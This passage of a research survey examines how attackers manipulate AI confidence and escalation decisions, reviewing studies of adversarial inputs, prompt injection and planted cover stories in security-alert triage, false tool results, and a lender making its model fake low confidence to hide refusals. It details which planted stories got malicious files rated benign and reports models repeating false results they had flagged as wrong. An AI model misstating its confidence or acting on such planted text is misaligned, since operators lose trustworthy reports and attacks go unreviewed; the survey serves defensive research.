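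The control tests suggest that lowering a model's confidence reliably takes deliberate design, as raising it does, and that spoiling the input is not enough. Blurring the pictures barely changed how often Liu and colleagues' cascades escalated. In Obadinma and Zhu's tests, random words about uncertainty lowered stated confidence by less than one point on average.

Obadinma and Zhu expect attacks that raise confidence to have less effect, because the models are already so confident. That is true on average, but an attacker who wants to prevent an escalation only needs to raise scores that are below the threshold. If the refund agent reports 60% confidence for a blurred photograph, the score can rise by up to 40 points, and the attacker needs only 15 to reach the threshold.

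An attacker may be able to make the confidence score misleading without raising it, by making the model less accurate. Obadinma and Zhu also tested a standard set of adversarial inputs designed only to cause wrong answers. These inputs reduced accuracy but lowered stated confidence by at most 5%. If an altered request cuts the refund agent's true probability of being right from 90% to 50% while the agent still reports 88%, it pays the refund when it should have escalated.

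This makes suppressed escalation the greater worry for the refund agent, even though fewer experiments have targeted it. The mistake costs more, and an ordinary attack on the answer may be enough to cause it.

### Filters and robust training

The simplest defense is to clean up inputs before the model reads them, but it has worked poorly. Liu and colleagues tried compressing the pictures, adding random noise and reducing the number of colors. Compression helped most, but none of these brought escalation back to its normal level. Obadinma and Zhu tried rewording the prompts and randomly changing characters in them. Both left much of the attack's effect in place and changed the model's confidence on unattacked prompts. Two filters meant to catch suspicious prompts missed most of the attacks.

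Sun and colleagues got somewhat better results with three filters that look for odd text, such as improbable words or unusual strings of characters. On the headlines task, where the attack had cut accuracy from 78% to 23%, the filters raised it to between 41.5% and 50%. Stricter settings stopped more attacks but also damaged more inputs that had not been attacked. The strictest version of one filter stopped 79% of attacks but wrongly acted on 45.5% of ordinary questions.

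With rates like these, the refund shop's filter could do more harm than the attacker. If 10 of 1,000 requests carried an attack, the filter would catch about 8 of them and also flag about 450 honest requests. If the shop sent every flagged request to the employee, the honest ones would fill the review queue with hardly any effort from an attacker, and reviewing them would cost $4,500. Letting the 8 attacks through would cost at most $240 more than reviewing them.

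Developers can instead train the model to withstand attacks. In adversarial training, they generate altered inputs and teach the model to answer them correctly. This can protect the answers without protecting the confidence score. Galil and El-Yaniv found that a network with standard adversarial training was not much more resistant to their attack.

*Robustness Meets Uncertainty* (Sournac, Ben Jmaa and Braeckeveldt, 2026) compares a wide range of newer training methods on image classifiers that can abstain. Several methods made the classifier more accurate under attack but worse at ranking its answers by how likely they were to be wrong. Such a classifier makes fewer errors overall, but more of them get past the confidence threshold.

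A less accurate model may be the better one for an agent that can escalate. Suppose one version of the refund agent is wrong on 40 of 100 attacked requests but assigns low confidence to all 40. It escalates those 40, which costs $400, and pays the other 60. A second version is wrong on only 30 but assigns high confidence to 20 of them. It pays those 20, which costs $800, and escalates the other 10, which costs $100, for a total of $900. A benchmark that reported only accuracy would rank the second version higher.

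Sournac and colleagues propose Evidential Adversarial Training (EV-AT), which trains the confidence score as well as the answer. The network produces an amount of evidence for each possible label, and a label's probability is its share of the total. During training, the method looks for the small change to each image that most disturbs these amounts, then penalizes the network for the resulting change in evidence. Sournac and colleagues report that EV-AT achieves a better combination of accuracy and ranking than earlier methods on ordinary, attacked and corrupted images.

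They also prove a limit on how far the probabilities can move if the evidence changes only a little. Suppose an attacker can raise or lower the evidence for each label by at most a factor of k. The attacker does best to multiply the evidence for one label by k and divide the evidence for all the others by k, which multiplies the odds on that label by k². To raise the refund agent's confidence from 60% to 75%, the attacker must double the odds from 1.5 to 3, which requires k to be at least √2, or about 1.41.

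If an operator could guarantee a smaller k, nobody could turn a 60% case into a payment in this way. EV-AT makes large shifts in evidence less likely for the kinds of alteration used in training, but it does not guarantee a limit on how far a new alteration could shift the evidence.

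## Does prompt injection stop AI triage systems from alerting a human?

In the experiments so far, attackers changed a model's confidence with altered pixels, typos or strings of extra words. Ordinary sentences can also mislead a model about whether a case is safe. The closest tests come from computer security, where companies use language models to triage alerts, deciding which ones a human analyst should investigate and which the system can close. Closing an alert counts as acting, and passing it to an analyst counts as escalating. An intruder wants the system to close any alert about the break-in, which would be a suppressed escalation.

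### How an intruder's words reach the model

A company's computers record events such as logins, web requests and program launches. Detection software flags suspicious events and groups related ones into alerts. A language model then reads each alert and the events behind it, and gives a verdict. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026) simulated such a system for an organization of 200 people. Each day, 422,509 events produced 4,732 suspicious signals and 85 alerts for the model.

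The model labeled each alert "malicious", "benign" or "needs review" and gave its confidence in the label. A "benign" label with a confidence of at least 0.7 closed the alert, and any other result sent it to an analyst. By the threshold rule, 0.7 is the right cutoff only if a missed attack costs about 3.3 times as much as a review. If a review costs $10 and a missed attack costs $10,000, the cutoff should be 0.999.

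An intruder can influence an AI triage system's verdict without access to the system, because the records it reviews contain text the intruder wrote. Logs store the web addresses visitors request, the usernames they try and the commands they type. The author of a malicious program chooses the names and text inside the file. *Poisoning the Watchtower* (Pandey and Bhujang, 2026) points out that a single web request can carry both an attack and the text meant to hide it.

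### Missed attacks without any planted text

Triage models close many real alerts even when nobody is trying to mislead them. In *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) tested five common agent designs on 1,247 alerts, 225 of which came from an attack. Each agent could search the surrounding logs before dismissing or escalating an alert. The designs missed 40.4% to 70.2% of the attack alerts. Two detection rules about failed web requests had produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts, so a few repeated misjudgments could explain many of the misses.

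An agent should investigate more thoroughly before dismissing an alert than before escalating it, because a dismissal may go unchecked. The five designs ran about as many searches before dismissing as before escalating, and four of them retrieved fewer records before dismissing. When their searches found nothing, four of the five dismissed at least 88% of attack alerts, as if an empty result were evidence of safety. Tsegai and colleagues then built AIDA, which requires stronger evidence for a dismissal and has separate agents challenge and judge each decision. It missed 3.1% of the attack alerts and escalated 18.4% of all alerts, slightly more than the 18.0% that came from the attack.

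Canale's models also missed many attacks. Gemini 3.1 flash-lite, a small and cheap model, closed about 90% of the false alarms, but it also closed 31 of the 59 alerts that contained evidence of an attack. The larger Gemini 4 closed 21 of the 59. One attack can set off several alerts, so Canale also counted the attacks for which a model closed every alert. Of the 39 attacks that the detection software had found, flash-lite closed every alert for 17 and Gemini 4 did so for 12.

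### Planted instructions rarely work on their own

Planted text can mislead a triage model in two ways. A planted instruction tells the model to, for example, ignore its earlier instructions and label an entry benign. Planted evidence makes the activity falsely appear legitimate.

Pandey and Bhujang tested several kinds of planted text on GPT-4o mini, an older OpenAI model. For each test, they generated 200 log entries, 120 of them malicious, and planted text in one field of each malicious entry. The model labeled the entry, summarized it or recommended a response. A bare instruction to ignore earlier instructions never got a malicious entry labeled benign, and the same instruction also failed when disguised as encoded text. They ran no separate test without planted text, but these failures can serve as a baseline because they show that the model could recognize the attacks.

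Newer models also resisted hidden instructions. In *ALIBI*, Choi, Jung and colleagues (2026) hid explicit instructions in 35 malicious programs that Gemini 2.5 Pro had identified correctly, and the model rated none of them benign. When Canale added fixed instruction-like text to every field the intruder could write to, flash-lite closed one extra case but kept open three that it would otherwise have closed. Gemini 4 closed no extra cases.

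Instructions worked much better when combined with a false claim. Pandey and Bhujang's most effective text for changing labels was a fake security-team note marking the entry as already approved. With no defense in place, GPT-4o mini labeled 68% of the malicious entries benign.

A forged ending to the log, followed by a fake final verdict, changed only 17% of the labels but corrupted 96% of the summaries. The corrupted summaries left out the attack, played it down or concluded that nobody needed to act, without calling the entry benign outright. An operator who monitored only for "benign" labels would have missed all of them.

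### Planted evidence can work without an instruction

Choi and colleagues designed an attack that contains no instructions. They added a block of text to 50 malicious Windows programs, in a part of the file that never runs, so the programs behaved as before. The text presented each program as part of a real security product and gave ordinary reasons for its suspicious features. This was plausible because real security software also monitors other programs and captures screens. The researchers fixed the method in advance and made one attempt per file.

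Software extracted each file's text, metadata and list of system functions, and a model rated the file benign, unknown, suspicious or malicious. Gemini 2.5 Pro had rated 35 of the 50 unaltered programs malicious, so Choi and colleagues used those 35 to compare three models. A strict success is a fall from malicious to benign, and a soft success is a fall from malicious to any lower rating. The tier shift is the average number of steps the ratings fall, up to three. The file counts in the table are calculated from these three measures.

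| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5.5 Pro | Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict success | 85.7% | 0% | 0% |
| Soft success | 88.6% | 71.4% | 42.9% |
| Mean tier shift | 2.60 | 0.80 | 0.43 |
| Files rated benign | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| Files rated unknown | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Files rated suspicious | 1 | 22 | 15 |
| Files rated malicious | 4 | 10 | 20 |

The soft rates for GPT and Claude may overstate the effect, because Choi and colleagues compared these models' ratings with Gemini's original ratings instead of each model's own. GPT-5.5 Pro rated nine files suspicious both with and without the added text. If all nine are among the 35, the attack lowered at most 16 of its ratings, not 25.

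If a system using GPT or Claude closed only the files rated benign, all 35 would still reach an analyst. But Choi and colleagues note that analysts usually start with the files rated malicious, so a lower rating can delay a review, or prevent it if the analysts run out of time.

The attack worked best when the story explained the program's features. With a simpler version of the text, Gemini rated 40% of the files benign when the program was described as an academic sample and 51% when it was described as an authorized security test. The figure rose to 83% when the program was described as a security product testing itself, because that explained each feature. This story fit 40 malicious Linux programs less well, since many resembled software for hijacking small internet-connected devices. Gemini rated 40% of the Linux programs benign, while GPT and Claude lowered their ratings on fewer than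 10%.

Canale tested whether an attacker could find convincing stories automatically. A language model wrote text for the fields an attacker controls, received only the triage model's verdict, and tried again. The stories that worked described approved maintenance or routine checks. Canale excluded the cases that the triage models had closed without planted text (19 of 46 for flash-lite and 4 of 28 for Gemini 4). Flash-lite closed 6 of its remaining 27 cases after one attempt and 15 within eight. Gemini 4 closed 4 of its remaining 24 after one attempt and no more in the next three.

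Real intruders rarely find out whether an alert closed, so the one-attempt rates of 22% and 17% are probably more realistic. But an intruder could practice on another model. Canale tried stories written against the two Gemini models, unchanged, on a small model fine-tuned for triage. Without planted text, that model closed 5 of 34 cases. With it, the model closed 11 if the attacker could choose the best story for each case.

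Most of the attempts led the triage model to call the case malicious. An intruder who wants to fill the analysts' queue might therefore find it easy to force escalations, since any suspicious-looking text could be enough. None of the three studies measured this.

### What a higher confidence bar changes

Canale also tested a stricter set of rules, called a harness. It lets the model close an alert only if the model's stated confidence is at least 0.9 and the alert's risk score is below 0.9. Ordinary software calculates the risk score from the unusual signals around a person or device, giving rarer signals more weight.

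The harness roughly halved the success of the planted stories. Within eight attempts, Flash-lite closed 8 of the 27 cases, down from 15 without the harness. Within four attempts, Gemini 4 closed 2 of 24, down from 4, a difference of only two cases. The harness raised the confidence bar and added the risk limit at the same time, so these results don't show how much each change contributed.

The confidence bar is probably weaker protection than it sounds. Canale's figures imply that without planted text and with the bar at 0.7, flash-lite closed 81 alerts, of which 45 (56%) were false alarms. With the harness, it closed 60, of which 38 (63%) were false alarms. So even when the model stated at least 90% confidence that an alert was benign, it was wrong more than a third of the time. Over half of the alerts in this simulation came from attacks. In a real company, a far smaller share would, so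 a larger share of the closures would be correct even if the model were no better at recognizing attacks.

The Brier scores also show poor calibration. Flash-lite scored 0.25, the same as a model that always states 50%. Gemini 4 scored 0.18.

Canale's fine-tuned models gave a confidence of 0.9 in every answer because their training examples always used that number. The higher confidence threshold therefore had no effect on them, and only the risk limit protected the alerts. In one complete system, such a model made the final decision on 25 attacks and missed 15 of them, even without any planted text.

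Further training made some of these models more willing to close alerts. Canale gave them 1 point for closing a false alarm and took away 1 for closing an attack. Sending an attack to an analyst earned half a point, and sending a false alarm earned nothing. Ignoring the points for citing the right evidence, closing an alert scores higher on average than sending it to an analyst whenever the chance of an attack is below 40%. The scheme therefore trains a model to close an alert when it is more than 60% sure the alert is false. Before this training, one model closed 36% of the alerts about kinds of attack it hadn't seen. Afterward, it closed between 43% and 86% of them in six runs. Canale treats the reward scheme as a possible but unproven cause. Raising the penalty for closing an attack to 5 points reduced these closures in one run but not in another.

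The three studies provide little direct evidence about how planted text changes confidence. Pandey and Bhujang recorded only the model's outputs. Canale did not compare stated confidence before and after an attack. However, the eight cases that got past the harness show that planted evidence can produce a false "benign" verdict with at least 90% stated confidence.

Choi and colleagues measured changes in stated confidence only for files whose rating stayed the same. GPT's confidence fell by an average of 7.4 percentage points for files it still rated malicious, and Claude's fell by 1.9. Gemini's confidence didn't change for the four files it still rated malicious, and its false "benign" ratings came with high confidence. Raising the confidence threshold would therefore do little to stop this attack on Gemini.

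Lower confidence in a correct "malicious" verdict can also help an intruder if the system responds to attacks automatically. In another of Canale's simulations, the system isolated the affected computer or account when the model called an alert malicious with at least 80% confidence. The median time to contain an attack this way was 8.9 minutes, compared with 28.7 minutes when analysts reviewed every alert. An intruder who pushes the model's confidence below 80% forces an escalation and might gain about 20 minutes.

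Canale's recommended system relies less on the model's confidence. It sends every alert with a risk score of 0.9 or more straight to analysts, and a few rare, severe signals also bypass the model. As a result, 102 of the 127 attacks it detected reached analysts regardless of what the model concluded. The automated attacker targeted seven of the others. Gemini 4 closed the targeted alert in two of those seven, but both attacks had set off another alert that stayed open, so the system lost none of the seven. The test was small, though, and on new simulated data the system lost 4 of the 23 attacks left to Gemini 4, even without planted text.

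### Defenses against instructions and against false evidence

Pandey and Bhujang tested three defenses. One put tags around each log field and instructed the model to treat the contents as untrusted data. Another added a filter that removed suspicious phrases. The last combined the tags with a short list of permitted outputs. Averaged over all the planted texts and tasks, the attack success rate fell from 26.6% with no defense to 11.8% with the last defense. But this average includes two kinds of planted text that rarely or never worked, and an attacker would choose the most effective kind. The table shows the highest success rate of any planted text against each defense.

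| Defense | Labels | Summaries | Recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68% | 96% | 39% |
| Tags | 17% | 75% | 37% |
| Tags and phrase filter | 22% | 35% | 21% |
| Tags and permitted outputs | 33% | 38% | 20% |

By this measure, no defense was best for every task. Tags alone gave the lowest rate for labels, although the filter's rate was within the margin of error. Restricting the outputs left labels more exposed than tags alone did, because the planted text still reached the model and could influence which permitted answer it chose.

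Tags and filters target instructions, so they offer less protection against a false statement that looks like ordinary data. Canale's prompt told the model to treat every field as untrusted data and never as an instruction. False claims about approved maintenance still worked because the model followed the prompt but treated the claims as true.

Choi and colleagues tested a prompt meant to counter false evidence. It warned the model that an attacker controls the text in a file and told it to check any claims in that text about the program. This cut the number of files that Gemini rated benign from 29 to 15 out of 35. The test included no legitimate programs, so it doesn't show how many safe files Gemini would send to analysts under this prompt.

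A better defense is to check the claims with ordinary software before the model reads them. Choi and colleagues suggest verifying a program's digital signature instead of trusting text that names the program's maker. They did not test this. A company could also look up whether a maintenance ticket exists.

### How these rates compare with prompt injection in general

General tests of prompt injection usually measure whether planted text can make an agent do something its user wouldn't want. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a large public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. They planted text in emails, files and web pages, and could revise it after seeing the agent's response. In most scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the agent also hid what it had done. In one scenario,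 which resembled a suppressed escalation, attackers had to use text in a marketing email to make an assistant mark an urgent email about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of its summary.

Attack success rates ranged from 0.5% per attempt for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Even when most attempts fail, a persistent attacker may eventually succeed. Participants found at least one attack that worked on Opus 4.5 in 13 of 37 scenarios, and on Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. However, they had more information than most real attackers, since they could see the conversation and knew exactly which action to cause.

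Newer models do better. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports tests using 1,810 existing attacks from the same series of competitions. With safeguards on, GPT-6 Astra had an estimated 8.5% chance of failing at least once in 15 attempts at a scenario, compared with 27.0% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's result is much better than Gemini's 8.5%, which was the failure rate per attempt. However, the attacks were fixed in advance, and an attacker who could adapt them to Astra might succeed more often.

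In a separate OpenAI test, an automated attacker succeeded in about 0.2% of attempts, down from 3.8%. OpenAI had trained Astra against this kind of attacker, so the rate might be higher for unfamiliar attacks. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) followed in November, with a newer version of Astra.

Prompt injection can succeed much more often when an attacker makes repeated attempts. According to VentureBeat, Anthropic's February 2026 system card for an earlier Claude model reported that a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the success rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. If every attempt without safeguards had an independent 17.8% chance of success, an attacker would almost certainly succeed within 25 attempts, so some scenarios must have been much harder to attack than others.

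In the competition, 8.5% of attempts against Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded, even though people could revise their text. In Choi and colleagues' test, a single cover story with no revisions changed the same model's rating from malicious to benign on 86% of the files. The tests differ too much for an exact comparison, but the way models are trained may explain the gap. Developers train models to refuse unauthorized actions, and closing an alert is an authorized part of a triage agent's job. A model can act on a planted story without breaking any rule, so a low success rate for prompt injection is weak evidence that the model will also reject false evidence.

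## Do agents discount tool results that are false but look normal?

A tool can mislead an agent without any planted text. For example, the fraud-checking service might falsely report to the refund agent that a refund is safe, in its usual format and with no error message, so that nothing looks wrong. An ideal receiver would never be worse off on average for having the service, because it could ignore replies that weren't worth following. But language-model agents often do far worse with misleading tools than they would if the tools returned nothing.

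### Why the test needs a tool that returns nothing

Tests of faulty tools usually compare agents that receive true results with agents that receive false ones. Even an ideal agent would perform worse without the true results, so a drop in performance doesn't show that an agent handled the false ones badly. A test also has to measure how the agent performs without the tool, because ignoring the tool would have been better only if the false results made the agent perform worse on average than it does without them.

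Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) ran this comparison in *Don't Blindly Trust It*. Their agents answered questions by searching a set of Wikipedia pages, with at most eight steps per question. The search results contained the right evidence, misleading evidence or no evidence, while the instructions, tools and settings stayed the same. An agent that found no evidence had to rely on what it already knew. Removing the search tool would have had the same effect, but the researchers would have had to change the instructions too, and the new wording could have affected the scores.

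### When a false result is worse than none

Most of the tests used HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from more than one page. Answers to these questions were scored by F1, which measures how closely their words match the correct answer, up to 100. Other tests used FEVER, in which the agent judges whether evidence supports a claim, and a smaller test used school math problems with a calculator. The misleading searches returned paragraphs from pages the agent had not asked for, and the misleading calculator gave results that were off by about 10%.

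| Test and model | True results | No results | Misleading results | Break-even share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, Qwen2.5-3B | 42.1 | 11.4 | 0.3 | 73% |
| HotpotQA, Qwen2.5-7B | 44.8 | 22.3 | 4.7 | 56% |
| HotpotQA, Llama-3.1-8B | 39.1 | 2.9 | 0.1 | 93% |
| HotpotQA, GPT-4o | 65.8 | 52.7 | 2.8 | 21% |
| FEVER, Qwen2.5-7B | 84.2 | 67.1 | 11.0 | 23% |
| FEVER, Llama-3.1-8B | 68.2 | 42.5 | 3.1 | 39% |
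| Math, Qwen2.5-7B | 83.0 | 52.0 | 14.0 | 45% |

Every agent did worse with misleading results than with none. This alone doesn't prove that the agents fell short of an ideal receiver, whose guarantee covers the average over true and false results. A receiver that rightly trusts a reliable tool will also do badly on the rare occasions it is wrong. The last column, calculated from the other three, gives the share of questions an attacker would have to corrupt before the agent did better without the tool.

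GPT-4o has the lowest break-even share because it scores highest without the tool. True results add only 13 points to that score of 52.7, while misleading ones subtract 50. If an attacker corrupted more than 21% of the questions, an ideal receiver that was told the share would ignore the tool and still score 52.7. If GPT-4o behaved as it did in the test, its average score would keep falling as the share rose.

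The misleading paragraphs are better evidence of a failure. They were mostly irrelevant, so an ideal receiver would have learned almost nothing from them and scored about as well as it would have with no results. GPT-4o used 7.81 of its eight steps on average, which suggests it kept searching when it should have answered from memory.

More plausible false results also lowered scores. When searches returned wrong pages on a closely related topic, Qwen2.5-7B scored 9.5, less than half its score with no results. A better search tool raised its score with true results to 54.9 but left the other two scores almost unchanged, so a weak search tool doesn't explain the problem.

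The attacker did need to control more than the first result. When only the first result was misleading and later ones were true, Qwen2.5-7B scored 39.1, well above its score with no results. An agent that consults a tool many times can recover from one false reply. But the refund agent might query the fraud-checking service only once per request, and then it would have no later results to correct a false one.

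### Agents that give up right answers

These models are old, and most are small. Yang and colleagues tested 14 newer models with three tools, falsifying only the part of each tool result that answered the question. The adoption rate is the share of cases in which the model's final answer included the false content. The override rate is the same share, counting only questions the model had answered correctly without the tool in at least two of three tries. The model would usually have been right on those questions if it had ignored the tool.

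| Tool | Right without the tool | Adoption rate | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | 54.7% | 68.0% | 56.4% |
| Another agent that summarizes documents | 28.8% | 40.1% | 26.8% |
| Code executor | 85.3% | 35.5% | 33.5% |

Larger models did somewhat better. On 90 search questions, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6 adopted the false content 49% to 59% of the time and abandoned 33% to 40% of their correct answers.

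A model has good reason to trust web search in general, since true results raised the accuracy of six of the models from about 53% to 94%. The four GPT models had less reason to trust the code executor, since they solved 85% to 94% of the arithmetic problems on their own. They still gave up about half or more of those right answers when the executor returned a wrong number.

The models rejected many absurd results. They adopted search results that answered an unrelated question only 12.6% of the time. They adopted numbers from the code executor 14.7% of the time when the sign was wrong and 56.3% of the time when it was right. Attackers therefore do best with errors that look normal.

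Wang and Vemuri (2026), in *When the Tool Decides*, tested agents with a tool whose errors were not planted by an attacker. The agents sorted academic papers into 40 subjects. The tool, a separate model trained on which papers cite each other, returned a subject and a confidence level. The agent could make a separate call for an anomaly score designed to flag likely errors.

The Qwen2.5-7B agent gave the same answer as the tool 97.6% to 99.2% of the time, although the tool was right on only 30% of the hardest group of papers and 71% of the easiest. In 83% of cases, the agent made a single call and never saw the anomaly score. Agreement with the tool rose from 60% for a 1.5-billion-parameter model to 98% for the 7-billion-parameter one. The agents were instructed to consult the tool, which explains why they called it but not why they almost always copied its answer. At these accuracy rates,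 a refund agent with a 75% threshold should have escalated all three groups of papers.

### Do models trust tools more than text?

One possible explanation is that models give extra weight to anything that arrives as a tool result. Yang and colleagues presented the same false content to six models as a tool result, as information from the user and as background text. The models adopted a false number 40.2% of the time when it came from a code executor and 1.8% of the time when it came from the user. For web search and document summaries, tool results had no such advantage. The gap for the code executor may exist because the models had no executor to rely on in the other two conditions and worked out the arithmetic themselves.

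*Does a Tool Result Carry More Authority Than Plain Text?* (Bronder, 2026) tested this on one model, Claude Opus 5. The model had to name the color code assigned to an item or answer "abstain". When a tool result stated a false code, Opus 5 adopted it in 14 of 24 trials, and in 7 of 24 when Bronder repeated the test four days later. When the same claim appeared in one of the model's own earlier messages, Opus 5 never adopted it.

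This may reflect the model's instructions more than any special trust in tools. In Bronder's third test, the instructions announced both a tool result and a plain-text record, and told the model to inspect both. Opus 5 adopted the false code in 57 of 60 trials when the tool result contained it and in all 60 when the plain text did. If the instructions matter more than the format, an attacker could do just as well by writing to any record that the agent is told to read.

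Opus 5 also had no evidence against the false codes, so following them was a reasonable way to complete the task. The override rates in Yang and colleagues' tests are more worrying, because those models had already shown they could find the right answer.

### Reliability labels are signals too

Yang and colleagues found that reliability labels, which a tool's operator could add to show an agent which results to doubt, had only a small effect when attached to false search results. On matched questions, a "Low" label reduced adoption by 4.0 percentage points compared with no label, while a "High" label made no measurable difference. The "Low" label worked only when the instructions told the model to consider reliability.

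Such a label is a confidence signal, and an attacker who controls the tool's output could write it. Replacing an honest "Low" with "High" would raise adoption by about 4.4 points. Deleting the label would work almost as well and might look less suspicious. Training models to rely more on labels would make honest labels more protective but also make false ones more harmful.

Yang and colleagues labeled only false results, so their test can't show whether an attacker could force escalations by marking true results "Low". Bronder's experiment hints that this might work. When extra fields around the tool result marked it as unchecked, Opus 5 abstained in 18 of 36 trials, compared with 11 of 36 without those fields. Its correct answers on true records fell from 11 of 12 to 3 of 12, yet it still adopted 15 of 24 false codes.

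Opus 5 had no way to tell the true records from the false ones, so the extra abstentions may all have fallen on true records by chance. The sample is also too small to be sure that the warning increased abstention overall. If it did, an attacker could use false warnings to make an agent escalate sound cases.

### Doubts that don't change the answer

Some models noticed that a result was wrong and used it anyway. Yang and colleagues read the reasoning of two Qwen models in cases where the models had adopted a false number from the code executor. The models mentioned a problem with the result in 88% and 96% of these cases, and wrote down the correct number in 73% and 64%. Nearly every model also called the code executor more often when its results were false. Yet across the search and code tests, only 4.2% of the answers that repeated false content included a warning to the user, and most of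 those warnings came from one model, Muse Glimmer.

Similarly, Zhang and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-7B was more likely to fail in runs where it expressed more doubt after the first search. The model could therefore sound unsure and still follow the misleading evidence.

These doubts could help an operator decide when to escalate. Zhang and colleagues trained a simple statistical model to predict failure from the first search, using clues such as expressions of doubt and how well the page title matched the question. Given a failed and a successful Qwen2.5-7B run, it identified the failed one about 80% of the time. It did no better than chance when later searches returned true results, because many runs recovered.

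Yang and colleagues got a much clearer signal by training a classifier on three models' internal activity just after the code executor replied. They used only cases in which the model went on to accept the result, and the classifier separated true results from false ones almost perfectly. Many of the false numbers were wildly wrong, though, and the researchers didn't test the classifier against an attacker trying to fool it. They also tried using the signal to shift the models' internal activity during the task. At the best setting for one Qwen model, adoption fell from 58% to 45%, but accuracy rose only from 23% to 29%.

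### Checks that return to the same source

Agents told to be skeptical still accept many false tool results. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, a warning that tool results might be unreliable raised F1 by only 1.4 to 5.7 points. Yang and colleagues told models to check suspicious results by using the tool again in a different way, which lowered the rate at which they adopted false results from 75.4% to 70.0% for search and from 40.2% to 30.4% for code. Telling models to compare search results with their own knowledge lowered the search rate slightly further, to 67.6%, but it also lowered accuracy from 94.2% to 90.9% when the results were true.

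Zhang and colleagues also tried a check outside the model, in which software ran each search twice and passed on the result only if the two largely matched. When the attacker corrupted 70% of results, the check raised Qwen2.5-7B's score by 5.9 points but lowered Llama-3.1-8B's by 4.8.

The check let no false results through, but it also rejected many true ones. With 30% of results corrupted, it accepted only about half of all results, roughly the share expected if both copies had to be true. When the check rejected a result, the agent had to answer from memory, which Llama could rarely do. At the highest corruption level, the check raised the success rate by 27 points on questions Qwen could answer without tools and made almost no difference on the others. The refund agent has a better fallback than either model because it can send a request to the employee for $10 whether or not it knows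 the answer.

Running a search twice helps only if the false results differ between runs, so an attacker who returned the same false result both times would pass the check.

Tao and Yin (2026), in *When Tools Silently Lie*, looked more closely at what agents find when they check. In their benchmark, ToxicBench, agents analyze small tables of data. Software between the agent and its tools alters a result, for instance by attaching the highest revenue to the wrong store, but leaves the table intact. Three agent frameworks running a GPT model had success rates between 92% and 99% on 118 tasks, and the altered results lowered these rates by 26, 32 and 39 percentage points.

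Many of these agents never checked the false results. On the numerical tasks, GPT-5.4-mini in one framework adopted the false answer without questioning it in 79% of the runs where it received one. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in 26% of such runs in the same framework.

Other agents checked and still got the wrong answer, mostly because of the evidence they found. When the attack altered only one result, running the whole task again raised Claude Haiku 4.5's success rate from 89% to 100%. A second run with explicit instructions to check the first answer reached only 90%. The plain retry worked because the attack was over by then and the agent saw true results, but it roughly doubled the running time.

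When the attack could alter later results too, Tao and Yin found 101 cases among 1,572 runs in which an agent checked a false answer and then adopted it. In 78 of these, every relevant check returned an altered result. In each of the other 23, at least one check returned an unaltered result, but automatic scoring could find the correct answer in only one of those 23 cases.

A controlled test with three public datasets supports the same explanation. When the second attempt received true evidence, agents that started over were right in all 48 trials, and agents that reviewed their first attempt were right in 47. When the evidence was false, neither group was right in any trial. Bronder got a similar result by giving Opus 5 a reliable, independent way to check the codes. The model used this check in every trial and adopted none of the 96 false codes.

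None of ToxicBench's original 133 tasks offered a source independent of the original table, so an agent could check a result only by rereading that table through the same system. If someone had altered the table as well, even a perfect retry would have failed. The refund agent would have the same problem if it checked the fraud service's result by querying it again.

Wang and Vemuri's agents and the ToxicBench agents that never checked failed because they didn't question the tool's results. In most of the 101 ToxicBench cases, though, the agents failed because they lacked independent evidence. The Qwen models that wrote down the correct number but reported the false one had already questioned the tool and had evidence against its result, so more checking might not have helped them.

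### None of these agents could escalate

No agent in these experiments could pass its decision to a person or a stronger model, and most had to give an answer, however doubtful. ToxicBench counted a refusal to answer as a recovery only if the task's scoring rules allowed it. Opus 5 could abstain in Bronder's test, but abstaining had no stated penalty, so the test can't show whether the model abstained too much or too little.

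In *Trust No Tool*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2026) came closer to testing the choice between acting and escalating. Their benchmark, TRUST-BENCH, contains 1,970 cases in which an agent tries out a tool three times and then proposes a final action. A separate safeguard must then execute or reject the action. Each malicious case has a harmless counterpart that looks much the same, so a safeguard can't score well by rejecting everything. The scoring penalizes executing a malicious action more heavily than rejecting a harmless one.

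GPT-5.4, acting as the safeguard without special training, rejected 78% of the malicious actions and 80% of the harmless ones, so its verdicts were useless for telling the two apart. Yan and colleagues trained a safeguard called VISTA-Guard, which summarizes how the tool behaved during the trial uses before judging the final action. The next table applies the two safeguards' error rates to a refund shop with 1,000 requests, 100 of them wrong, and assumes that the shop escalates whatever the safeguard would reject.

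| Safeguard | Malicious actions executed | Harmless actions rejected | Cost to the shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 22.2% | 80.4% | $8,900 |
| VISTA-Guard, best version | 4.2% | 5.0% | $1,600 |
| VISTA-Guard, unfamiliar tools | 2.4% | 25.5% | $3,400 |

Paying every request would cost $4,000, so the shop would do better to ignore GPT-5.4's verdicts. VISTA-Guard would save money even with unfamiliar tools, where it rejects a quarter of the harmless actions. That error rate would be much harder to accept if rejection were final, because about 230 customers would not get refunds they were owed. With escalation, an employee would approve those refunds for $10 each. TRUST-BENCH doesn't let agents escalate, so it doesn't test whether they would escalate at the right times.

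## What if the component that reports confidence has aims of its own?

An outside attacker has to get a false figure past the system's builders, but a company that owns a model can train it to report low confidence whenever that suits the company. An agent in a team can also misstate how sure it is of its answer. In both cases the false figure comes from the component that is supposed to supply it, so filtering out planted text and altered inputs doesn't help.

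### A lender that disguises refusals as uncertainty

*CONFIDENTIAL GUARDIAN* (Rabanser, Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2025) describes a lender that wants to turn away certain applicants. Because refusing them outright could lead to charges of discrimination, the lender makes its model report low confidence in their cases. The model then abstains, and their applications go to a slow review with demanding paperwork, where some applicants give up. Regulators see few refusals, and each abstention looks like ordinary caution.

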